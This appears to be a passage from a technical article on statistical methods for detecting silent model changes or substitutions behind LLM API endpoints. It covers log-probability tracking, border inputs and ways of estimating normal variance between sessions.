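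The comparison gave each test 100 requests to the endpoint, which is a fair comparison for a tester who pays per request. But the rank test also used 10,000 local answers per trial, and the Hamming test had only ten prompts, compared with 25 in its original experiments. Gao and colleagues found that the Hamming test's power rises with the number of prompts if the number of answers per prompt stays the same, so the test can perform better than the table shows.

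The rank test is limited more by its need for a trusted copy of the model than by its statistical power. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying how a provider runs a model, points out that the rank test needs the reference model's logits, whereas the MMD test needs only samples from the two sources. A tester cannot get these logits for a closed model such as GPT or Claude, but can still use the Hamming test or an energy distance to compare the model's answers from March and April.

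### When only some answers come from another model

Averaging over a whole collection dilutes a partial substitution. If an endpoint sends a fraction $w$ of requests to another model $A$ and answers the rest honestly, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P,\,(1-w)P+wA\big)=w^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,A)$$

If a provider replaces 10% of its answers, the distance is therefore only 1% of what it would be if the provider replaced all of them. The corresponding measure for the rank test shrinks in the same way.

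This dilution helps explain why neither test detected a 10% substitution in *API-TAIL*, whose thresholds also had to allow for every configuration an honest provider might use. A separate check used ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, which is closer to Gao and colleagues' procedure. The Hamming test still failed to detect either of two substitute models, even when they supplied a quarter of the answers.

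The method that *API-TAIL* proposes instead looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. Like the rank test, it requires a local copy. Each answer gets the score

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ is the average surprisal that the local copy would expect at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. If 100 tokens are equally likely, choosing one of them adds nothing to the score, although its probability is only 1%. A token with the same probability adds a lot where the local copy was almost certain of another.

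The method then finds the temperature at which the scores of all the answers add up to roughly zero. If an honest endpoint's temperature is slightly higher than expected, every answer's score shifts a little, and this step removes most of that shift. Finally, the tester counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with the highest threshold needed for any honest configuration.

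With 200 requests and a 10% substitution, this method detected the main substitute models between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the length of the answers. False alarms stayed below 7% at all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. But the method almost never detected one deployment of Qwen3.6-27B in long answers when it was substituted for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. It also flagged endpoints with 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits based on short answers. This suits a tester who cares only about substituted models, but not one who wants to detect quantisation.

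### A missing space

A test can correctly detect a difference that hardly matters. Zhu and colleagues compared Mistral 7B on their own machine with the same model on Hugging Face's inference service. The Hamming test reported a difference in every trial, while the rank test reported one in only 19%.

Zhu and colleagues traced the disagreement to a missing space. The service left out the space at the beginning of each answer, which moved every later character one place to the left. For example, "the cat" and the same text with a space in front don't match at any position. Restoring the space reduced the Hamming test's rejection rate from 100% to 21%. The missing space barely affected the rank test, presumably because that test averages over all the tokens in an answer and very few of them changed.

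The Hamming test's result was correct, since the two distributions of text did differ. The difference could matter to software that attaches the answer directly to the preceding text, because two words would run together. But anyone who took the result as evidence that the provider had substituted the model would have based that accusation on a blank space. Comparing a few answers side by side, with the spaces made visible, would have revealed the cause.

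Some smaller difference may have remained even after the space was restored. The rejection rate of 19% is well above the 5% that the rank test should give for identical models, and above the 6% that it gave when Zhu and colleagues moved Mistral to another type of GPU.

Gao and colleagues also tested a kernel based on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Although this kernel allows for insertions, it detected the 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B only 16% of the time, against 79% for the Hamming kernel. Its similarity score shrinks exponentially with the number of edits, so two long answers count as similar only if they are nearly identical, which is also the problem with exact matching.

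### Comparing meaning

Some testers want to ignore differences in wording as well as spacing. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" give a patient the same advice, but they have few words in the same positions. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use this example to argue for comparing meanings. They convert each answer into an embedding and measure the similarity of two answers by the angle between their embeddings. They compare the similarities within the baseline with those between the two groups, and use a permutation test to find the p-value.

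The drawback is lower sensitivity to everything else. Rauba and colleagues state that a non-significant result means only that the test found no shift in meaning under the chosen similarity measure, not that the distributions of text are the same. They also found that p-values generally depend on the embedding model. When they compared GPT-4's answers with those of several other language models, only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly at the sample size they used. With that prompt and that many answers, a provider could have replaced GPT-4 with one of the remaining models without the test detecting the change.

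## Can single-token queries reveal very small changes?

Tests on long answers need hundreds of requests and still often miss a model with 8-bit weights. Chauvin and colleagues published two methods that cost less and are far more sensitive, although they use only the first token of each answer. One method tracks the log probabilities that some services return. The other needs only black-box access and uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

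A single-token query can reveal a small change because most changes to a model affect all of its weights, which alters its logits even for prompts unrelated to the change. The log-probability method therefore uses an arbitrary prompt, the single letter "x".

### Log probability tracking

The tester sends the same prompt many times and asks for one token of output each time. With each token, the service returns the log probabilities of the most likely candidates, usually 5 to 20 of them. These numbers fluctuate with server load and hardware even if the model stays the same, so the tester compares averages.

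Suppose a service lists only the top three tokens, and the tester sends "x" twice in March and twice in April:

| Request | "Hello" | "It" | "What" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, first | −0.70 | −1.20 | −2.90 | not listed, so −2.90 |
| March, second | −0.72 | −1.18 | −2.88 | not listed, so −2.88 |
| April, first | −0.80 | −1.10 | not listed, so −2.70 | −2.70 |
| April, second | −0.82 | −1.12 | not listed, so −2.66 | −2.66 |
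| Difference between monthly averages | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

When a token is missing from a list, the tester fills in the lowest value on that list, because the missing token's log probability can't be higher than that. This rule prevents a token that drops from third to fourth place from producing a large difference, but it also hides how far the token fell. In the table, "What" seems to become more likely in April, although its true log probability could be anything up to about −2.7.

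The test statistic is the average of the absolute differences over all $n$ tokens that appear in any list:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods. In the example, $S$ is 0.15.

A permutation test then gives the p-value. The tester shuffles the month labels among the requests but keeps each request's list of numbers intact, so the test needs no assumption about how the tokens' log probabilities depend on each other. Two requests per month are too few, because the p-value can't fall below 1 in 3. With ten per month, it can fall to about 1 in 92,000.

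Comparing log probabilities takes far fewer requests than comparing sampled answers. In the example, the probability of "Hello" drops from about 49% to 44%. A tester who saw only the sampled tokens would need roughly 1,800 answers from each month to detect that drop 80% of the time at a significance level of 0.05. With log probabilities, ten requests from each month would be plenty, because the values within each month differ by only a few hundredths.

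### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure how small a change each method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies receive between 1 and 512 steps of fine-tuning, with each step using a single real conversation. Others lose between 0.1% and 100% of their weights, or have random noise of varying strength added to every weight. Another group receives LoRA fine-tuning, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices instead of the original weights.

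They applied this to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 altered copies. They compared each copy with its original 1,000 times and each original with itself 1,000 times, using ten outputs per prompt from each side. To imitate a busy server, they processed the log-probability requests in batches with other people's real prompts.

They ran two other methods on the same copies. The first compares accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The second, Gao and colleagues' test, uses the maximum mean discrepancy with the Hamming kernel on 25 prompts.

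The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | 48 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | about 220,000 | $332 |
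| Hamming test | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | about 49,000 | $146 |

The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one answer to each prompt every hour. A test with ten old and ten new answers per prompt therefore uses 20 hours of data. Running a complete test every hour would cost 20 times as much for all three methods, so the ratios between their costs would stay the same.

The difference in cost is certain, but the difference in average accuracy between log probabilities and algebra questions is less certain because the intervals overlap widely. Log probabilities have a clearer advantage for small changes. Log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when about 0.1% of the weights were removed, while the algebra questions needed 6% removed to reach the same AUC and the Hamming test needed 50%.

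All three methods detected LoRA fine-tuning poorly, probably because it changes a model so little. In the smallest Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Prompt length had little effect. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the AUC differed by only about one percentage point between the shortest ("x") and the longest (33 tokens).

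An AUC of 0.9, which they treat as good performance, is well below what a reliable alarm needs. If the statistics for changed and unchanged models followed two bell curves of equal width, a method with this AUC would detect 57% of changes at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 30% at a rate of 1%. A monitor that runs every hour needs a false-alarm rate much lower than 1%.

### Monitoring 189 endpoints

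Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. For this monitoring, they replaced p-values with a stricter alarm rule. Each hour, they computed $S$ by comparing the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its average over 100 recent values.

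The second condition prevents repeated alarms at endpoints that always fluctuate a lot. The figure of twelve standard deviations doesn't translate into a false-alarm rate, because consecutive values of $S$ share almost all their data and need not follow a bell curve.

The first condition filters out small shifts. If $S$ is 1.0, the probabilities of the listed tokens have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The change in the example above, with an $S$ of 0.15, would not have counted. The field study therefore tested for far larger changes than the benchmark did, so we can't use it to estimate how often providers make tiny ones. The rule could also miss a gradual change, because it compares each day only with the day before.

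The rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the changes appeared in both the free and the paid version of a model, so there may have been only 35 separate events. Chutes had the most, with 11 across 71 endpoints, while OpenAI had none across 19.

Of the 37 alarms, 34 concerned open-weight models, where users might expect more stability because the weights are public. Most of the monitored endpoints served such models, but that explains only part of the difference. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three alarms in 11.3 years of monitoring, summed across their endpoints. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, about four times the rate.

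Nobody knows how many of the alarms were correct or how many changes were missed, because there is no list of real changes to check against. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

At least one alarm probably had a trivial cause. At Chutes, the text of the listed tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change in the software that converts tokens to text. The method treats a renamed token as one token disappearing and another appearing, so $S$ can be large even if the model's calculations have not changed.

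### Border inputs

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Their second method works without log probabilities by using border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely next token.

Suppose "Yes" and "No" have equal logits and a small update raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.05. At temperature 1, the share of "Yes" answers rises from 50% to 51.2%, and a tester would need thousands of answers to notice the difference. At temperature 0.01, the same update raises the share from 50% to 99.3%, and a handful of answers is enough to suspect a change.

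If "Yes" had started with a lead of 1, a low temperature would have made the change harder to see. At a temperature of 0.01, the model would have answered "Yes" almost every time before and after the update.

Chauvin and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio. For a small change to the weights in the direction $h$, at temperature $\tau$, its square is

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{\tau^2}\,h^{T}J_z^{T}\,\Sigma\,J_z\,h,\qquad \Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{T}$$

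The matrix $J_z$ describes how the logits respond to the weights, so $J_z h$ lists how fast each logit changes. The expression after $1/\tau^2$ is the variance of these rates, weighted by $p$, the token probabilities at temperature $\tau$. If all the logits change at the same rate, the variance is zero and the token probabilities stay the same.

With only two tokens, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{\tau^2}$$

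where $p$ is the probability of the first token and $d$ is how fast the gap between the two logits changes. In a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. If one token leads by a gap $\Delta$, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. This exponential shrinks faster than $1/\tau^2$ grows, so the ratio falls to zero. With $d$ equal to 1, the values are:

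| Temperature | SNR² with a tie | SNR² with a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 100 | less than 0.000001 |

The best possible test needs a number of samples inversely proportional to SNR². A tied prompt therefore needs about a hundredth as many samples at temperature 0.1 as at temperature 1.

Border inputs are also sensitive to hardware. Cooper and colleagues measured a typical shift of 0.063 between types of GPU, which at a temperature of 0.01 would turn an even split into 99.8% against 0.2%. If the outputs for a border input change, we therefore can't tell from them whether the weights or the GPU changed.

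Exact ties between real numbers should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the many ties they observed to rounding and to fluctuations in the logits between requests. They usually ran the method at a temperature of exactly zero, where the answer varies only because these fluctuations change which token has the highest logit. The theory instead assumes independent draws with equal probabilities. Requests that share a batch could all return the same token, and the split between the two answers could depend on how busy the server is.

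The behaviour at temperature zero is also partly unexplained. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin reports that the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit as the temperature approaches zero, but differs from that limit at exactly zero.

### Why three samples are not enough

To find border inputs, the tester sends thousands of very short prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. A prompt with two equally likely answers passes this check 75% of the time. The tester then collects 50 reference answers for each chosen prompt and later sends each prompt three more times to look for a change.

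Under the simplest decision rule, which follows from the theory, the tester reports a change if the reference contains both "Yes" and "No" but the new sample contains only one of them or includes a token that the reference lacks. This rule almost never misses a model that now always gives the same answer.

However, an unchanged model also often gives three identical answers. If "Yes" and "No" are equally likely, the probability of three "Yes" answers is 1/8, as is that of three "No" answers, so the rule raises a false alarm in 25% of checks. With five such prompts and an alarm whenever any of them gives three identical answers, the rate rises to $1-0.75^5$, or 76%.

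No rule for a single prompt with three new answers can avoid this problem, because an unchanged model that happens to say "Yes" three times looks exactly like one that now always says "Yes". In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead measure how far the new answers are from the reference and average over several prompts. They use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares:

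$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

If the reference is split evenly between two tokens, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5 and a split of two to one gives 0.17. An unchanged model averages 0.25, and a model that has collapsed to one of the tokens always gives 0.5. An unchanged model would average 0.5 over five prompts only if it gave three identical answers to each prompt, which has a probability of $0.25^5$, or about 0.1%.

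Averaging also helps with uneven splits. If a prompt's reference is 90% "Yes" and 10% "No", an unchanged model gives three identical answers in 73% of checks, but the distance is then nearly always only 0.1.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check is still too high for a study with many endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and those roughly 1,200 checks would produce about one false alarm. They therefore counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. If the days are independent, chance alone would almost never produce that pattern with five evenly split prompts. One endpoint had only a single border input, so it was less protected against false alarms. Its chance of reaching 0.5 on four given days in a row was about 0.4%.

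Requiring a shift to last removes alarms caused by unlucky samples or a brief disturbance, but not those caused by a lasting change in hardware or routing.

A threshold of 0.5 also makes the test somewhat less sensitive. If every prompt starts returning only one of its two old tokens, the average distance will be close to 0.5, and small imbalances in the reference determine whether it falls above or below the threshold. With a reference of 60% "Yes" and 40% "No", the distance is 0.4 if the model now always outputs "Yes" and 0.6 if it always outputs "No". The rule detects a change most reliably when entirely new tokens appear, as they probably would if the provider replaced the model.

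### Border inputs in the laboratory and on commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models of up to 9 billion parameters. Between 0.5% and 6% of the 20,000 short prompts they tried on each model were border inputs. With five of these and three new answers to each, the AUC was about 0.9 overall and 0.87 for copies with a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks of this size would cost $2.20 per year at GPT-4.1's prices.

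They also tried many settings for the rival methods, including a temperature of zero. At about the same cost, the best black-box rival was the Hamming test at temperature zero, which scored only 0.61. It could reach 0.88, but at $67 per year. Both figures are far better than its 0.670 for $146 in the first benchmark. The two benchmarks used different sets of models, but the Hamming test's settings probably explain part of its poor result in the first.

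Five prompts with ten answers each outperformed one prompt with 50 answers. A single border input may be insensitive to a particular change, but five are less likely to all be insensitive to it.

On commercial services, the first question is whether such prompts exist. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers:

| Search | Endpoints with at least one border input | Endpoints with at least five |
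|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts | 73% | 66% |
| 2,000 prompts | 76% | 69% |
| 2,000 prompts, including models that must reason first | 78% | 69% |

The study left out free endpoints and those averaging more than $0.50 per million tokens, so these shares may not apply to the most expensive models.

Whether a search for border inputs succeeds depends on the provider as well as the model. An earlier search found about 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic, but none in nearly 15,000 requests to the same model at Amazon Bedrock. If an endpoint's calculations don't fluctuate, it may return the same token every time at temperature zero, even when the top tokens are almost equally likely.

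Border inputs rarely carry over to other models. The odds of a prompt being a border input at one endpoint were 2.4 times as high if it was one at another provider of the same model, but only 1.07 times as high if it was one at an endpoint with a different model. A tester therefore has to search each endpoint separately, at an average cost of less than half a cent.

The daily monitoring used an earlier set of 93 endpoints, of which 53 had at least one border input. It revealed eight lasting changes in 23 days. Public records confirm one of them. According to Together AI's *Changelog* (2026), the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on 29 January.

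Together AI and the researchers disagree about how big this change was. The company presented it as an upgrade within the same lineage, with compatible behaviour. Its *Deprecations* policy allows such redirects after three days' notice, but the company promises no automatic redirects to models with materially different behaviour. Chauvin calls the new model "entirely different". Either way, the only confirmed detection was of a model replacement, which many less sensitive tests could also have found.

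Two more of the eight changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Chauvin and colleagues suggest a link to Together AI's decision on 23 January to redirect that model to DeepSeek-V3.1, since other providers may have made the same switch. This is plausible, but Together AI's changelog is weak evidence of what Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud did. The causes of the remaining five changes are unknown.

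### What the first token cannot show

Both methods depend on access that providers can withdraw. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 output tokens, although OpenAI's own service still accepted them. Testers could request 16 tokens instead, but each request would then be several times as expensive. Providers could also recognise a prompt as unusual as "x" and return stored values for it. Chauvin and colleagues think the risk to a provider's reputation would discourage this.

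Reasoning models are a bigger obstacle, because their first token belongs to the reasoning that precedes the answer. Some services let the tester switch the reasoning off or read it. Others hide the first token, as Chauvin and colleagues found with two of OpenAI's open-weight models on Amazon Bedrock. Border inputs also require a temperature near zero, which the tester can't set on models such as Claude Sonnet 5.

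A provider can also change a model's behaviour without affecting the first token. For example, it could shorten answers at busy times by raising the probability of the token that ends an answer. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare, since most realistic changes alter the weights. But a customer who pays for long reports would care more about shorter answers than about a slight shift in the log probability of "Hello".

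A tiny change isn't important just because a method can detect it. One step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation is unlikely to affect any user, yet both methods can often detect it. In the second benchmark, the algebra questions were poor at detecting fine-tuned copies, which suggests that the fine-tuning had little effect on the models' algebra. Someone who used these models only for algebra would have had little reason to worry if a test had detected the change. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose every systematic change, but they see their method as a cheap first check for deciding when to run a more thorough one.

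## How should normal variance be estimated?

A tester can call a deviation unusual only after measuring how much an unchanged endpoint normally varies. The permutation tests described so far mostly estimate this from the variation among individual answers. If the endpoint also varies from day to day, that estimate is too low and the test raises false alarms, however many answers the tester collects.

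### Three sources of variance

Suppose a tester sends each of 100 prompts 100 times, and the model refuses 10% of the requests. It may always refuse ten of the prompts and never refuse the other 90, so that all the variance lies between prompts. Or it may refuse each prompt 10% of the time, so that all the variance lies between repeated answers to the same prompt. If the tester repeats the test, the rate will be exactly 10% again in the first case but will fluctuate in the second.

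Real tasks differ in this way too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. The reverse was true of questions about logical validity.

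The third source of variance is the session, meaning one collection run, whose answers share a time, a server load and possibly a machine. We can write the score of answer $k$ to prompt $i$ in session $j$ as

$$s_{ijk}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\varepsilon_{ijk}$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average, $a_i$ is the prompt's deviation from it, $b_j$ is the session's deviation and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the random part of a single answer. With $P$ prompts, $S$ sessions and $K$ answers to each prompt in each session, the variance of the overall mean is

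$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{PSK}$$

More answers per prompt shrink only the last term. The session term shrinks only with more sessions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula without the session term. In one of its examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the mean by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

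The formula assumes that a session shifts all prompts by the same amount. If a session affects some prompts more than others, the tester can average each session's answers into one number and analyse those averages, which already include these uneven effects.

### Ten thousand answers from one session

Say a model refuses 10% of 10,000 requests in one session in March, and 13% of 10,000 in one session in April. If only sampling error matters, the standard error of the difference is

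$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.13\times0.87}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0045$$

The difference of 3 percentage points is about 6.7 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in ten billion comparisons.

Now suppose that the refusal rate of the unchanged endpoint varies between sessions with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each of the two sessions contributes its own deviation, and the standard error becomes

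$$\sqrt{0.0045^2+0.01^2+0.01^2}\approx0.0148$$

This reduces $z$ to about 2 and raises the p-value to about 0.04. Collecting a million answers per session instead of 10,000 would raise $z$ only to 2.1.

With a $z$ of 7, the refusal rates in those two sessions almost certainly differed. But the tester wants to know whether the difference is larger than usual for two ordinary sessions, and 20,000 answers from only two sessions can't settle that. If a heavy load raises the refusal rate by a point for a whole session, the answers scatter around the new rate much as they did around the old one, so the scatter within a session doesn't show how much the rate varies between sessions.

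In this example, two answers from the same session have a correlation of only about 0.1%, too small to notice by reading them. Yet 10,000 answers from one session give only about as much information about the endpoint's long-run refusal rate as 830 independent answers would.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares two ways to estimate how much a run's average score fluctuates. A tester can repeat the whole run a few times and compare the averages, or measure how much the answers to each question vary and combine these figures. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the first estimate had a variance about 500 times as large as the second. But the second method works only if answers to different questions vary independently. Wang notes that it fails for random seeds that affect many questions together, such as those used in training. A session's load or hardware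 can also affect many questions together, in which case the method gives a precise but wrong estimate of how much the average fluctuates.

At no extra cost, the tester could collect the same 10,000 answers per month in 20 sessions of 500, and $z$ would be about 5.4 instead of 2.

### How much do sessions differ?

Averages from different sessions vary partly because of sampling error, so the tester has to subtract that part. With $n$ answers per session and a variance of $\sigma_w^2$ among answers within a session, the estimate is

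$$\hat\sigma_b^2=\mathrm{Var}(\text{session averages})-\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}$$

The result can be negative by chance, in which case the usual estimate is zero.

For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) collected the most extensive data on normal variance. From August to October 2025, they sent the same physics question to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours. They averaged the scores for each set of ten answers and searched the series of averages for regular cycles. They attribute 20.3% of the variance in these averages to daily and weekly rhythms, with a combined swing of 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1.

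Judging by the paper's own figures, sampling error could explain nearly all the variation. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten answers would have a standard deviation of 0.082 even if all sessions were alike. The actual figure, calculated from the reported cycles, was about 0.083. The cycles could also be due to chance. The analysis covered almost 90 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of passing the significance threshold on noise alone, so about four would pass by chance, and six did. By the subtraction above, the standard deviation between sessions was probably between zero and 0.03. That range includes the one percentage point assumed in the refusal example, and ten answers per session are too few to narrow it much.

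Other evidence is mixed. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on the same task for five days and found fairly stable average results, although the service responded faster at the weekend. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on four dates about two weeks apart. At low reasoning effort, the model's accuracy ranged from 71% to 87%. Chance could explain that range if there were a few dozen answers per date, but almost certainly not if there were several hundred. Even if the difference is real, it may not be normal variation, because Google may have changed the model between the dates.

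Tasks in which a model writes and runs programs add further sources of variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores on a set of software tasks had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points between runs, even at temperature zero. With 500 tasks, independent variation in the answers could produce a spread that large without any difference between sessions. The setup can also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model scored 6 points higher on another set of programming tasks with unlimited computing resources than with strict limits. Anthropic says such effects add to the sampling error of one or two points. It has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, but has not measured this formally.

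Normal variation depends on the endpoint and the probe, so testers have to measure their own rather than reuse a figure from these studies.

### Clustered standard errors

Social scientists have long dealt with data in which observations come in related groups, such as pupils in the same school. Their usual tool is the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for language model tests with related questions. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score of answer $i$ in group $c$, and there are $n$ answers in total, then

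$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

For each group, the tester adds up the deviations from the overall mean and squares the total. Unrelated deviations mostly cancel, so the resulting standard error is close to the ordinary one. If whole groups lie above or below the mean, the totals are large and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests:

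| Test | Questions in a group share | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | An original question, translated into several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) uses the method in a safety test that measures how often AI agents break EU law. Its 600 requests are variations on only 60 originals, so it groups the variations by original.

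A tester can treat sessions as groups in the same way, but only with enough sessions. With a single session, the deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. A tester who applied it separately to the March and April data in the refusal example would conclude that both refusal rates were known perfectly.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested standard errors of this kind on simulated data. With 100 independent questions, the ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy in only 92.5% of cases. With small sets of grouped questions, both ordinary and clustered intervals were less reliable than they should have been. A Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups differ did better. The simulation favoured this model because its assumptions matched how the data were generated, but Bowyer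 and colleagues report that it generally did no worse than the standard intervals when its assumptions were wrong. A tester with 10,000 answers from five sessions still has too few sessions to rely on the standard intervals.

Clustered standard errors apply to averages, but many fingerprints produce a distance or another complicated statistic. For correlations, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) drew whole groups at random with replacement, recalculated the statistic each time and measured the spread of the results. A tester can resample sessions in the same way, although this also needs a reasonable number of sessions.

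### Comparing the same prompts

Some prompts attract more refusals than others. If the tester uses the same prompts in both periods, these differences cancel when the tester subtracts March's rate from April's for each prompt. For $P$ prompts with differences $d_i$, the paired standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{P(P-1)}\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Miller recommends this for comparing any two models on the same questions, because models tend to find the same questions hard. When the two sets of scores have equal variances, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to their correlation. (Miller's paper has a small error here: it gives the reduction as a third for a correlation of 0.5, but its own formula gives a half.)

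Wang measured the benefit of pairing results by prompt on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem could typically establish only differences of 11 percentage points or more. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 with many answers per problem. Pairing helps even more in change detection, because an unchanged model has the same underlying refusal rate for each prompt in both periods, apart from session effects.

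Pairing by prompt doesn't remove those session effects, because every pair has one answer from March and one from April. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* avoids the problem by sending both requests of a pair at the same moment. That works for comparing two settings or two endpoints, but not two dates. The closest substitute is to run the same probes in both periods on a model known to be unchanged, and subtract any shift in its answers. This helps only if the disturbance affects both models equally.

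### These prompts, or all such prompts?

Suppose a tester has 100 prompts about medication. In March the model never refused three of them, but in April it refuses those three every time, across many sessions. The other 97 show no change. The average refusal rate has risen by only 3 percentage points, but the model's behaviour on these 100 prompts has clearly changed.

It is less certain that the model now refuses more medication questions in general. For that claim, the 100 prompts are a sample from a much larger set, and another sample might have included no prompts of the affected kind. The paired standard error across prompts is 1.7 points, so the rise is about 1.75 standard errors from zero.

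NIST calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The ordinary standard error suits generalized accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation between questions, and a repeat of the test would use the same questions.

The null hypothesis $P=Q$ concerns only the tester's own prompts, so to raise an alarm the tester needs the variance between answers and between sessions, but not between prompts. The tester also needs the variance between prompts to claim that the model "refuses more" in general, rather than just on the prompts tested.

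### The cost of few baseline sessions

The tester has to use the baseline to estimate the standard deviation between sessions. With $S$ sessions, this estimate has a relative uncertainty of about $1/\sqrt{2(S-1)}$, or 35% with five sessions. If five session averages have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.6 to 2.9 points.

The $t$-distribution allows for this uncertainty. To compare one new session with the baseline, the tester calculates

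$$t=\frac{x_{\text{new}}-\bar x}{s\sqrt{1+1/S}}$$

where $\bar x$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the baseline session averages. At a significance level of 0.05, the critical value is 1.96 if the tester knows the standard deviation exactly, but 2.78 if it comes from five sessions. The last column below shows how far a new session must be from the baseline mean to count as significant when $s$ is one point.

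| Baseline sessions | Uncertainty of the standard deviation | Critical value | Difference needed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 4.30 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 35% | 2.78 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 24% | 2.26 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 16% | 2.09 | 2.1 |
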